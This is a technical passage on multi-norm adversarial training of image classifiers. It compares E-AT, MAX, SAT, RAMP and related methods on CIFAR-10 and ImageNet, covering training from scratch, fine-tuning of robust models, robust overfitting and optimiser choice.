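where L_1 and L_∞ now stand for averages over the training images. If the loss rises and falls in step with the error, the numerator points the same way as the gradient of the sum of the squared errors. Squaring penalises an uneven pair. The balanced network scores 50² + 50² = 5,000 and the uneven one 20² + 75² = 6,025, so this criterion prefers the balanced network, as the maximum does. E-AT thus lies between averaging the two norms and training only on the worse one.

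Training can also optimise the weights given to each attack. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) compares plain averaging over l-infinity and l2 attacks with training that searches for the most damaging weights. The search did slightly better overall, but not always, especially when one attack was much stronger than the other.

Leaving out l2 also brings E-AT closer to MAX. For a linear model, an l2 attack within the covered radius is never the strongest of the three, so dropping it doesn't change MAX. But the l2 attack still gets a third of the weight in AVG and a third of the batches in SAT, so dropping it does change the average.

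E-AT can't choose an attack separately for each image. Suppose an l1 attack would fool the network only on the first half of a batch and an l-infinity attack only on the second half. Both errors are 50%, so E-AT is equally likely to draw either norm, and either way half the images receive an attack that doesn't fool the network. MAX would use the attack that fools the network on each image.

This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two schemes on real data. Croce and Hein found that MAX chose l1 for only about a fifth to a quarter of images, while E-AT's odds give l1 closer to half the batches. Consistent with this, E-AT's trained ResNet-18 is 4.4 points more accurate than MAX's in l1 but 2.7 points less accurate in l-infinity. Since l-infinity is the harder norm at these radii, E-AT's extra l1 robustness adds nothing to its union accuracy.

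### Does drawing one attack at a time lose anything?

A single draw gives a noisier update than averaging over all the attacks, but the noise evens out over many batches. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, prove a version of this for a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. If the odds of drawing each attack settle down over time, training on one randomly drawn attack per batch converges to the minimum of the sum of the attacks' losses, weighted by those odds. The expected squared distance from that minimum also shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Neural networks don't have a strongly convex loss, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they reach this minimum.

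Long runs of the same attack are a possible weakness. Each update on l1 attacks can undo some of the network's l-infinity robustness, and the damage grows with the distance the weights travel before the other attack returns. For two attacks, Wang and colleagues derive an approximate limit on that distance. The average of the two robust losses, R_avg, does not rise as long as the weights move by less than

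$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where ψ is the angle between the gradient of R_avg and the gradient of the attack now in use, and λ_max measures how sharply the average loss curves. The limit is tight when the two attacks pull the weights in conflicting directions. With even odds, the longest run of one norm in a 391-batch epoch is typically about nine batches, which is very short compared with training on l1 for several epochs and then switching to l-infinity.

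Wang and colleagues found no benefit from a fixed order, although it would avoid long runs. They fine-tuned networks on 21 attacks, including the three lp attacks and 18 others such as blur and fog. On CIFAR-10, the weighted mean robust accuracy was 51.5% with averaging over all 21 attacks, 51.4% with SAT's random draws, 51.5% with E-AT's rule extended to 21 attacks, and 51.2% with a fixed order. Across three datasets, averaging took a mean of about 47,000 seconds and the other three methods about 2,400. These results suggest that sampling achieves about the same mean accuracy as averaging in a small fraction of the time, but they don't show how well random draws protect against the worst attack.

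Croce and Hein's 2022 results are consistent with this. SAT and AVG have the same objective up to a constant factor, and their union accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 40.4% and 40.1% on the ResNet-18, and 45.7% and 45.1% on a larger network.

The average loss may also be easier to optimise than the worst-case loss. Under assumptions that include a smooth loss and a well-behaved inner maximum, Xiao and colleagues bound how fast the gradient can change as the weights change. The bound is the largest of the three single-norm bounds for the worst-case loss and their mean for the average loss. A smaller bound allows larger steps. In their experiments, the test accuracy of networks trained with MAX and MSD fluctuated noticeably from one epoch to the next.

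### Training from scratch on CIFAR-10

For their 2022 comparison, Croce and Hein trained networks from random weights, using the standard radii. They trained a ResNet-18 for 80 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.05 that dropped tenfold after epoch 70, and reported the most robust saved version. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a wider and deeper network, for 30 epochs and reported the final version. The table gives the mean union accuracy in per cent and its standard deviation over three runs, followed by the seconds per epoch on one V100 graphics card. The fourth row is E-AT with even odds instead of the adaptive rule.

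| Scheme | ResNet-18 union | Seconds | WideResNet-28-10 union | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 466 | 47.4 ± 0.8 | 2,479 |
| MSD | 43.9 ± 0.8 | 306 | 46.9 ± 0.1 | 1,554 |
| E-AT | 42.4 ± 0.7 | 160 | 46.4 ± 0.3 | 921 |
| Uniform alternation | 42.4 ± 0.6 | 163 | 45.1 ± 0.7 | 939 |
| SAT | 40.4 ± 0.7 | 161 | 45.7 ± 0.6 | 925 |
| AVG | 40.1 ± 0.8 | 479 | 45.1 ± 1.1 | 2,771 |

E-AT's union accuracy is 1.6 points lower than MAX's on the small network and 1.0 point lower on the large one, but E-AT takes only a little over a third of the time. SAT takes the same time as E-AT, and E-AT's union accuracy is 2.0 points higher than SAT's on the small network and 0.7 points higher on the large one.

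The gain over SAT comes from different changes on the two networks. On the ResNet-18, it comes entirely from dropping l2, since uniform alternation is two points ahead of SAT and the adaptive rule adds nothing. On the WideResNet, dropping l2 lowers union accuracy by 0.6 points, and the adaptive rule then raises it by 1.3.

The ResNet-18 result is the more credible one. SAT uses l2 attacks in a third of its batches, which leaves fewer batches for l-infinity, the norm that limits union accuracy. Its l-infinity accuracy is 40.7%, compared with 42.7% for uniform alternation. The gap in union accuracy is about three times the standard deviation of a single run.

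The benefit of adaptive sampling on the WideResNet is harder to explain. The final test errors there would give l-infinity a probability of 0.55, the same as on the ResNet-18, where the adaptive rule made no difference. Such a small shift from equal probabilities is unlikely to explain a gain of 1.3 points on one network and none on the other. With three runs per scheme and standard deviations of up to 0.7, some of the difference is probably chance. The adaptive rule adds no meaningful computation, so there is no reason to leave it out, but these results are weak evidence that it helps in training from scratch.

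The schemes also used different inner attacks, which makes the comparison with MAX less reliable. Croce and Hein trained E-AT, SAT and uniform alternation with APGD, so comparisons among those three hold the attack method fixed. For MAX, AVG and MSD, they used ordinary PGD in l-infinity and l2, and SLIDE in l1. Because SLIDE is weaker than the l1 version of APGD, MAX might have done better with E-AT's attacks, and the true gap between MAX and alternating could be more than 1.6 points.

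When computing time is limited, the time E-AT saves may matter more than the accuracy it loses, because it can be used to train a larger network. Thirty epochs of E-AT on the WideResNet take about 7.7 hours and reach 46.4%, compared with about 10.4 hours and 44.0% for eighty epochs of MAX on the ResNet-18. The larger network's size may not account for the whole advantage, because it was also trained with a different loss, TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions on the original and the attacked image. The larger network is slower to run once trained.

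Newer papers report higher union accuracy than these baselines, but mostly in other settings. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised subnetworks and reaches 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 15.2% and 35.8% for MSD. *S2O* adds its weight regulariser to a multi-norm framework by Jiang and Singh and reports the best union accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii. Both sets use 12 in l1. The first uses 2/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, and the second uses 8/255 and 1.5. The hull covers an l2 radius of only 0.31 in the first case and 0.61 in the second, so both settings fail the check for leaving out l2 attacks, and these results can't be compared with E-AT's.

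### Robust overfitting and the choice of optimiser

In robust overfitting, a network trained for too long keeps improving on attacked training images while its robustness on new images falls. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the attack used in training. In a 2026 study of optimisers, Yan and colleagues show how much robustness a network can lose to robust overfitting when training alternates between l1 and l-infinity attacks. They trained for 100 epochs and drew one norm per batch, but don't specify the probability of each.

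Their ResNet-18, trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), had a union accuracy of 40.4% at its best checkpoint and 35.1% at its last. Its accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 79.2% to 81.2% between the same two checkpoints, so anyone tracking only that figure would have missed the decline. The 5.3-point drop in union accuracy is larger than the gap between MAX and AVG on the ResNet-18 in 2022, so when training stops can matter more than which scheme is used.

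Yan and colleagues compared SGD with AdamW and Muon. AdamW scales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. Muon treats a layer's update as a matrix and adjusts it to change the layer about equally in every direction. Each cell in the table gives the union accuracy in per cent at the best checkpoint and then at the last. All rows except the final one are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
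|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.4 / 35.1 | 36.5 / 32.4 | 39.3 / 37.8 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 37.2 / 35.0 | 37.9 / 37.1 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.5 / 33.3 | 34.7 / 34.6 | 39.2 / 11.1 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 29.6 / 24.8 | 12.0 / 13.5 | 27.0 / 19.2 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 32.5 / 26.6 | 11.2 / 10.6 | 28.2 / 21.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20.2 / 7.8 | 2.5 / 6.4 | 16.2 / 2.5 |

SGD is the safest default in this table, with the best checkpoint on the ResNet-18, both transformers and ImageNet. Muon does better on the wider convolutional networks, by a negligible 0.2 points on one and 2.6 on the other. AdamW is a poor choice for transformers here, since random guessing among ten classes would already classify 10% of unperturbed images correctly.

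Muon's main advantage is speed. On the ResNet-18, it reached a union accuracy of about 40% within 10 to 15 epochs, when SGD was still at 25 to 35%. This could be useful when there is only time for a short run. An epoch takes about as long with any of the three optimisers, and alternating the norms adds almost no time. With SGD, 100 epochs on the WideResNet-34-20 took 51 hours 59 minutes with alternation and 51 hours 47 minutes with l-infinity attacks alone.

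A fourth optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), largely avoided the late decline. It computes each update at a nearby set of weights where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flatter regions of the loss. On the WideResNet-34-10, its union accuracy was 40.6% at the best checkpoint and 40.5% at the last, ahead of the other three optimisers. SAM needs two backward passes per weight update, but the attack takes up most of the training time, so a run with l2 attacks took only 12% longer with SAM than with Muon.

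With SGD, both WideResNets in this study scored below the ResNet-18, whereas Croce and Hein gained four points in 2022 by moving to a WideResNet. The training recipes also differed. Yan and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, starting SGD at a learning rate of 1.0 and reducing it after one third and two thirds of training. Croce and Hein trained their WideResNet for 30 epochs with a peak learning rate of 0.1, and its final version reached 46.4% without checkpoint selection. Short training may be the simplest protection against robust overfitting, although no experiment has isolated its effect here.

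Alternation itself improved the transformers' union accuracy only slightly. With SGD and l-infinity attacks alone, the best checkpoints already reached 28.1% for ViT-B and 30.3% for ViT-L. Adding l1 attacks raised these figures by 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points. The same change raised the ResNet-18's union accuracy from 8.1% to 40.4%.

The ImageNet figures call for more caution. Yan and colleagues tested on 2,000 images, so the margin of error on a score of 20% is nearly two points either way. They also give an l2 radius of 2 as the budget for both training attacks, evidently by mistake, so the radii they used are uncertain. Still, the fall from 20.2% to 7.8% with SGD is far too large for sampling error to explain.

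### Choosing when to stop

Yan and colleagues chose their best checkpoints by l-infinity accuracy on a small validation set. This works reasonably well when accuracy is lowest under l-infinity attacks, as it usually is on CIFAR-10, but it failed for AdamW on ImageNet. The selected checkpoint was slightly more accurate than the last one against l-infinity attacks (7.6% versus 7.3%) but much less accurate against l1 attacks (2.9% versus 9.2%), so it had less than half the last checkpoint's union accuracy.

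Muon's collapse on the WideResNet-34-20 would also have been easy to miss. Between the best and last checkpoints, l1 accuracy dropped from 47.7% to 11.1%, while l-infinity accuracy fell by only 2.1 points and l2 accuracy rose slightly. Yan and colleagues count this as robust overfitting, but a collapse confined to l1 looks more like catastrophic overfitting to the l1 training attack. Comparing the l1 error in the training log with the error under a longer l1 attack on the same training images would help settle which it is. If the network resists the short training attack but not the longer one, it has overfitted to the attack.

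Yan and colleagues recommend selecting checkpoints by union accuracy on validation images. This means setting aside some training images, attacking them in l1, l2 and l-infinity every few epochs, and keeping the weights that classify the highest share of images correctly under all three attacks. Holding out 1,000 images uses 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the check adds little computation to training unless the attacks are very long. At a union accuracy near 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse or a steady decline, but not to choose between neighbouring checkpoints that differ by half a point. The final accuracy has to be measured on separate test images, because the highest validation score will be partly due to luck.

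## Converting a model that is already robust in one norm

Most published robust classifiers withstand attacks in only one norm, usually l-infinity. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, were on average 23.5 points less accurate under the worst of several norms than under l-infinity attacks. The l-infinity-trained models lost the most accuracy to l1 attacks. In 2022 Croce and Hein showed that a few epochs of E-AT can make such a model robust in l1, l2 and l-infinity.

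### The fine-tuning recipe

Fine-tuning means training an existing model for a short time on a new objective. Here the new objective is E-AT's, and the steps are:

1. Load a model that someone has already trained adversarially in one norm.
2. Run E-AT for three epochs on CIFAR-10 or one epoch on ImageNet, with the adaptive rule choosing the norm for each batch.
3. On CIFAR-10, start with a learning rate of 0.05 for small networks or 0.01 for large ones. On ImageNet, start with 0.01, or 0.0005 for the transformer XCiT-S.
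4. Cut the learning rate tenfold after each third of the run.
5. If the original model learned from extra images, fill half of every batch with extra images.

For the last step, Croce and Hein used 500,000 additional images. They counted an epoch as complete after one pass through the 50,000 standard images, so three epochs use at most 150,000 of the extra ones.

Over five runs, this procedure raised the union accuracy of an l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 42.2%, almost the same as E-AT from random weights (42.4%). Its three epochs take eight minutes, compared with about three and a half hours for the 80 epochs from scratch. This saves time only if the starting model already exists, because training it on l-infinity attacks takes nearly as long as E-AT from scratch.

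The older schemes also work for fine-tuning. Starting from the same ResNet-18, MSD reached 42.6%, MAX 42.2%, SAT 41.0% and AVG 40.6%. E-AT trailed MAX by 1.6 points in training from scratch, but this gap disappears in fine-tuning, where E-AT takes about a third as long per epoch as MAX.

The adaptive rule had little effect. Compared with choosing each attack with equal probability, it added 0.7 points when the ResNet-18 had started from l1 training, 0.5 points when it had started from l2 training and nothing when it had started from l-infinity training. The standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.8 points, so some of these gains may be due to chance.

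### Results on CIFAR-10

Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent before and after three epochs of E-AT. An asterisk marks models trained with extra images. The two WideResNet-28-10 models had different original training recipes, so the table includes their years.

| Starting model | Trained on | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16* | l-infinity | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
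| WideResNet-28-10* (2020) | l-infinity | 62.9 → 53.9 | 67.2 → 76.0 | 10.8 → 56.9 | 10.8 → 50.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10* (2019) | l-infinity | 59.1 → 52.6 | 65.7 → 74.7 | 8.0 → 54.0 | 8.0 → 48.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | l-infinity | 56.6 → 49.3 | 63.7 → 71.8 | 8.5 → 51.2 | 8.5 → 46.2 |
| ResNet-50 | l-infinity | 50.9 → 46.0 | 59.4 → 70.1 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16* | l2 | 43.1 → 51.9 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |
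| ResNet-50 | l2 | 29.7 → 43.1 | 70.3 → 70.8 | 27.0 → 50.2 | 23.0 → 41.7 |
| ResNet-18 | l1 | 22.0 → 40.3 | 64.8 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 55.7 | 22.0 → 40.1 |

The 51.2% in the first row was the highest union accuracy anyone had reported on CIFAR-10 in 2022. With the extra images, an epoch on that network took over 10,000 seconds, so the conversion took a little over eight hours. Eighty epochs at the same speed would take more than nine days.

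The l2 column also supports leaving l2 attacks out of fine-tuning. Without them, every l-infinity model gained 8 to 11 points in l2, and the l2-trained WideResNet-70-16 lost only 2.5.

Conversion reduces l-infinity robustness, and the strongest models lose the most. The ResNet-50 loses 4.9 points and the WideResNet-70-16 loses 11.3. These figures come from 1,000 test images, so the standard error is about 1.6 points. That is small compared with the changes within each row, but larger than some of the differences between rows.

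### Results on ImageNet

A single epoch of E-AT produced the first ImageNet models with reported robustness in several norms. The perturbation radii are 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1. DeiT-S and XCiT-S are small vision transformers, and the two l-infinity-trained ResNet-50s come from different groups.

| Starting model | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
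| XCiT-S, l-infinity | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
| DeiT-S, l-infinity | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity (2021) | 68.2 → 60.1 | 36.7 → 29.2 | 15.6 → 42.1 | 0.0 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 22.6 |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity (2019) | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, l2 (2019) | 58.7 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

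SAT, which also samples l2 attacks, reached 19.4% starting from the 2019 l-infinity model and 21.1% starting from the l2 model, about two points lower than E-AT in both cases.

That comparison slightly favors E-AT, because E-AT takes longer than SAT on ImageNet. An epoch of E-AT took Croce and Hein 13.5 hours. An epoch takes 20 hours with l1 attacks and about 6 with either of the others, so an epoch of SAT, which uses l1 in only a third of its batches, should take about 10.7 hours. E-AT therefore takes about a quarter more time than SAT to gain its two points, and more than twice as much as l-infinity training alone. Running all three attacks on every batch would take roughly 32 hours per epoch, more than twice as long as E-AT.

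### Choosing the starting model

The best starting model is usually one already robust in the norm that will limit union accuracy at the end. On CIFAR-10 that norm is l-infinity. Averaged over five runs, the ResNet-18 reached a union accuracy of 42.2% when it started from l-infinity training, 40.3% from l1 and 39.4% from l2. The larger ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 each finished about one and a half points higher when they started from l-infinity training than from l2.

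On ImageNet, l1 is the limiting norm. The l2-trained ResNet-50 starts with 14.0% accuracy under l1 attacks and finishes with the highest union accuracy of the three ResNet-50s, while the l-infinity-trained ones start at zero. Architecture matters more than the starting norm, since an l-infinity-trained XCiT-S starts with almost no l1 robustness and still finishes 3.6 points ahead of the best ResNet-50 in union accuracy.

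The starting model's robustness doesn't have to come from an lp norm. Croce and Hein also converted a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations measured by a model of human perception. Its robustness rose from 27.7% to 42.3%, a result between those of the l-infinity and l2 versions of the same architecture.

Short adversarial fine-tuning works poorly on a model with no previous adversarial training. After three epochs, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reached a union accuracy of only 29.8%, and its accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 94.4% to 66.6%. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports a similar problem with CLIP, a vision-language model that matches pictures with text. Short adversarial tuning on ImageNet causes large drops in its performance on unperturbed inputs. The proposed alternative is to train CLIP adversarially from the beginning, which takes more computation than fine-tuning.

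A non-robust model can be a good starting point if training runs longer. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained a small vision transformer on l-infinity attacks for 50 epochs. It reached 31.8% robust accuracy starting from random weights and 39.1% starting from the weights of an ordinary classifier. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) also uses 50 epochs, with an attack radius that changes on a schedule. The first stage of the schedule lasts 12 epochs, enough for the model to become accurate on unperturbed images of the new task.

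Singh and colleagues also produced stronger ImageNet models than those available for the 2022 experiments. They replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a convolutional stem, which is a few convolutional layers. With their full training recipe, this raised the small transformer's accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1% against l-infinity attacks and from 15.1% to 26.7% against l1 attacks, although they never trained on l1 attacks. The models are promising candidates for conversion, but their l1 accuracy was measured at a radius of 75 and doesn't apply at the much larger radius of 255 used for E-AT.

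### What longer fine-tuning buys

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement in union accuracy comes in the first epoch. The l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 reached 42.8% union accuracy after one epoch and 43.4% after three. The l2-trained ResNet-50 and the l1-trained ResNet-18 gained more from the two extra epochs, 2.0 and 2.5 points respectively.

The next table follows two ResNet-18s further, one trained on l-infinity attacks and one trained ordinarily. Each row comes from a separate run.

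| Epochs of E-AT | l-infinity start: no attack | l-infinity start: union | Ordinary start: no attack | Ordinary start: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.3 | 41.2 | 66.6 | 29.8 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 43.1 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| 7 | 83.1 | 42.6 | 72.1 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 42.8 | 75.4 | 36.9 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 43.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 |

The robust model's union accuracy does not improve noticeably after five epochs. Its accuracy under l-infinity attacks stays near 45%, while its accuracy on unperturbed images and under l1 attacks keeps rising. The ordinary model is still improving after 15 epochs, but its accuracy on unperturbed images remains 8.6 points lower than the robust model's.

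On ImageNet, converting the l2-trained ResNet-50 over three epochs instead of one raised its score from 23.1% to 23.7%. The two extra epochs took 13.5 hours each, adding 27 hours of training.

### Why l-infinity robustness falls

Fine-tuning a robust model on attacks in only one of the two extreme norms can greatly reduce its robustness in the other. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the l-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16 on l1 attacks alone, it reached 70.2% in l1, but its l-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Three epochs of fine-tuning on l-infinity attacks raised the l1-trained ResNet-18's l-infinity accuracy from 22.0% to 44.2% but lowered its l1 accuracy from 60.3% to 25.4%.

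In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved a trade-off theorem showing that no training method could avoid this conflict on their toy dataset from the first section. The dataset's two labels are equally common. The strong feature equals the label y with probability p₀ ≥ 1/2, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1.

The l-infinity attacker has a radius of 2η, and the l1 attacker has a radius of 2. A simple attack in each norm is enough to prove the theorem. The l-infinity attack shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label, which moves its mean from yη to −yη, and leaves the strong feature unchanged. The l1 attack flips the sign of the strong feature, which uses the whole budget of 2, and leaves the weak features unchanged.

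| True label | Attack | Probability that the strong feature is +1 | Mean of the weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | l-infinity | p₀ | −η |
| −1 | l1 | p₀ | −η |
| −1 | l-infinity | 1 − p₀ | +η |
| +1 | l1 | 1 − p₀ | +η |

The first two rows are identical, although the true labels differ. A classifier sees only the features, so on any such input it gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Its error rates in those two rows must add up to at least 1. The same holds for the last two rows. Since both labels are equally common, averaging over them gives

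$$R_\infty+R_1\ge1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{R_\infty+R_1}{2}\ge\frac12$$

where R_∞ and R_1 are the error rates under the two attacks. Stronger attacks can only raise them. An attacker who may pick the worse norm for each input does at least as much damage as the average, so the error on the union is also at least one half.

For example, take 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02 and a strong feature that is right 95% of the time. The l-infinity radius is then 0.04. The table gives the percentage error rates under the best attack in each norm.

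| Classifier | l-infinity | l1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 5.0 | 100.0 | 52.5 |
| Adds up the weak features | 97.7 | 2.4 | 50.1 |
| Always answers +1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The first two classifiers each withstand attacks in one norm very well but are useless against attacks in the other. More data or a larger network would not help, because the attacks make examples of the two classes indistinguishable.

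The theorem shows that a conflict can exist, but not how large it is on real images. In experiments on digits and photographs, Tramèr and Boneh found that training against several attacks usually lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with training against each one alone.

Part of the loss could instead come from forgetting, where the new training overwrites what the model had learned. The ResNet-18 results suggest that forgetting is not the main cause on small networks. A ResNet-18 trained only on l-infinity attacks reaches 48.1% robust accuracy in l-infinity, which drops to 44.3% after fine-tuning with E-AT. A network trained with E-AT from random weights reaches only 43.0%, although it had no earlier robustness to forget. There is no such comparison for the largest models, but forgetting is more plausible there because three epochs of fine-tuning can hardly replace the long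 training and extra data behind their original robustness.

### RAMP: attacking in both norms and pairing the predictions

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, set out to solve the problem of forgetting. They fine-tuned an l-infinity-trained model for one epoch, measured its accuracy on its training images, and found that it lost much of its l-infinity robustness under both E-AT and l1 training. Their method preserved 14% more union robustness than E-AT after that epoch.

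RAMP attacks every image in both l1 and l-infinity. Let p^∞ and p^1 be the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels under the two attacks. The first part of the loss is MAX restricted to two norms, so it uses whichever attack has the higher loss on each of the N images in the batch:

$$\mathcal L_{\max}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(L_1(x_i),\,L_\infty(x_i)\big)$$

The second part is the logit-pairing loss. It looks only at the set C of images that the network still classifies correctly under the l-infinity attack, and penalises any difference between the two sets of probabilities:

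$$\mathcal L_{KL}=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_j p^{\infty}_{ij}\,\log\frac{p^{\infty}_{ij}}{p^{1}_{ij}},\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\max}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{KL}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Jiang and Singh set λ to 0.5 for fine-tuning. A larger λ lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

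Suppose there are two labels and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 under the l-infinity attack and 0.4 under the l1 attack. The l1 attack has the higher loss, −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92. The divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.18, which adds 0.09 to the total. If the l-infinity attack had fooled the network, the image would add nothing to the pairing loss. The pairing therefore encourages the network to extend correct answers from one norm to the other.

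At the standard CIFAR-10 radii, the l-infinity and l2 balls have larger volumes than the l1 ball. A cube with the same volume as the l-infinity ball would have sides of 0.063, compared with 0.037 for the l2 ball and 0.021 for the l1 ball. Jiang and Singh are therefore wrong to justify choosing l1 and l-infinity by saying that these balls have the largest volumes, and their rule would pick l-infinity and l2 instead. The covered-radius check gives the pair they used, and it is the better guide.

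For training from scratch, RAMP adds gradient projection. In each epoch, the program trains one copy of the network on unperturbed images and another on attacked images, both from the same weights. For each layer, let g_n and g_a be the resulting changes to the weights. The program keeps the first change only as far as it agrees with the second:

$$g_p=\max\big(0,\cos(g_n,g_a)\big)\,g_n,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\beta\,g_p+(1-\beta)\,g_a$$

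With β = 0.5 and a cosine of 0.4, the layer moves by 0.2g_n + 0.5g_a. If the two changes point in opposing directions, it moves by 0.5g_a alone. On a ResNet-18 trained only in l-infinity, the projection raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%. The projection adds little time because the extra epoch on unperturbed images takes 6 seconds, compared with 78 for the adversarial epoch. The fine-tuning version of RAMP leaves out the projection and uses only the two-part loss.

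RAMP takes a little more than twice as long per epoch as E-AT, mainly because it runs both attacks on each batch. On an A100 graphics card, an ImageNet epoch took 9.7 hours with RAMP and 4.3 hours with E-AT for a ResNet-50, and 22.6 hours with RAMP and 10.6 hours with E-AT for XCiT-S.

### RAMP beside E-AT

Jiang and Singh reran E-AT on the models from 2022 and tested both it and RAMP on all test images. The table gives union accuracy in per cent at the standard radii, alongside the 2022 figures. All the starting models had been trained on l-infinity attacks.

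| Starting model | E-AT, 2022 | E-AT, 2024 rerun | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2020) | 50.1 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2019) | 48.7 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 26.7 | 23.4 | 29.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2019) | 21.7 | 17.8 | 20.9 |

RAMP beats the rerun of E-AT in every row, but its advantage is less certain on ImageNet, where the rerun scores three to four points below the 2022 results. Jiang and Singh used a smaller batch and a lower learning rate, one fifth of the original for XCiT-S, so the rerun may understate E-AT's performance. RAMP scores 2.4 points above the 2022 figure on XCiT-S and 0.8 below it on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The improvement on the WideResNets is more convincing because the two E-AT figures nearly agree there.

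RAMP's improvement over E-AT doesn't always come from preserving l-infinity robustness. It mostly does on the 2019 WideResNet-28-10, where l-infinity accuracy is 55.9% with RAMP and 51.8% with E-AT. On the WideResNet-70-16, the two methods have almost the same l1 and l-infinity accuracy, and RAMP's l-infinity accuracy of 54.7% is still nearly eleven points below the starting model's. RAMP's union accuracy is higher there because the l1 and l-infinity attacks fool more of the same images, as expected from pairing the predictions. On XCiT-S, RAMP is 6.2 points more accurate than E-AT in l1, but 2.4 points less accurate both in l-infinity and on unperturbed images.

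On a small network, the extra time RAMP takes per epoch might be better spent on more epochs of E-AT. On the ResNet-18, E-AT reached 43.1% after five epochs, in less time than RAMP took to reach 42.9% after three. RAMP did better in longer runs, reaching 43.6% after five epochs compared with 42.8% for ten epochs of E-AT, but this difference is within the noise of the E-AT runs.

Results for training from scratch are also mixed. On the ResNet-18, RAMP reached 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for MAX and 42.4% for E-AT in 2022. On a WideResNet-28-10, it reached 45.8%, above the E-AT rerun at 44.0% but below the 46.4% reported in 2022. RAMP is most worth its compute for converting a large l-infinity model, where its gains are clearest and retraining from scratch is least practical.

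### Adding new attacks later

A deployed model may need more than one conversion, because researchers keep inventing attacks. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) extended E-AT's sampling rule to arbitrary attacks and tested it on repeated conversions. They started with an l2-trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for ten epochs each time a new attack arrived. The new attacks were StAdv, which slightly shifts parts of the image, then l-infinity, then Recolor, which changes the image's colours.

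Training only on the newest attack led to severe forgetting, with accuracy under StAdv falling from 54.5% to 11.2% when the l-infinity attack was introduced. With E-AT's rule, which also keeps sampling the older attacks, it fell only from 54.3% to 48.1%. After all four attacks had been introduced, union accuracy was 2.5% when training on the newest attack alone and 29.4% with E-AT's rule.

Dai and colleagues then added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's outputs:

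$$R=\frac{r_1+\dots+r_N}{N},\qquad r_i=\max_{\tilde x\in A_i}\big\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde x)\big\|_2$$

Here z gives the outputs before they are converted to probabilities, N is the number of images and A_i is the set of perturbed versions of image x_i that the current attack allows. They proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most the sum of these distances for both attacks, plus a sampling term. This penalty compares the attacked outputs with those on the original image, so it needs only one attack per batch, whereas RAMP compares the outputs under two attacks.

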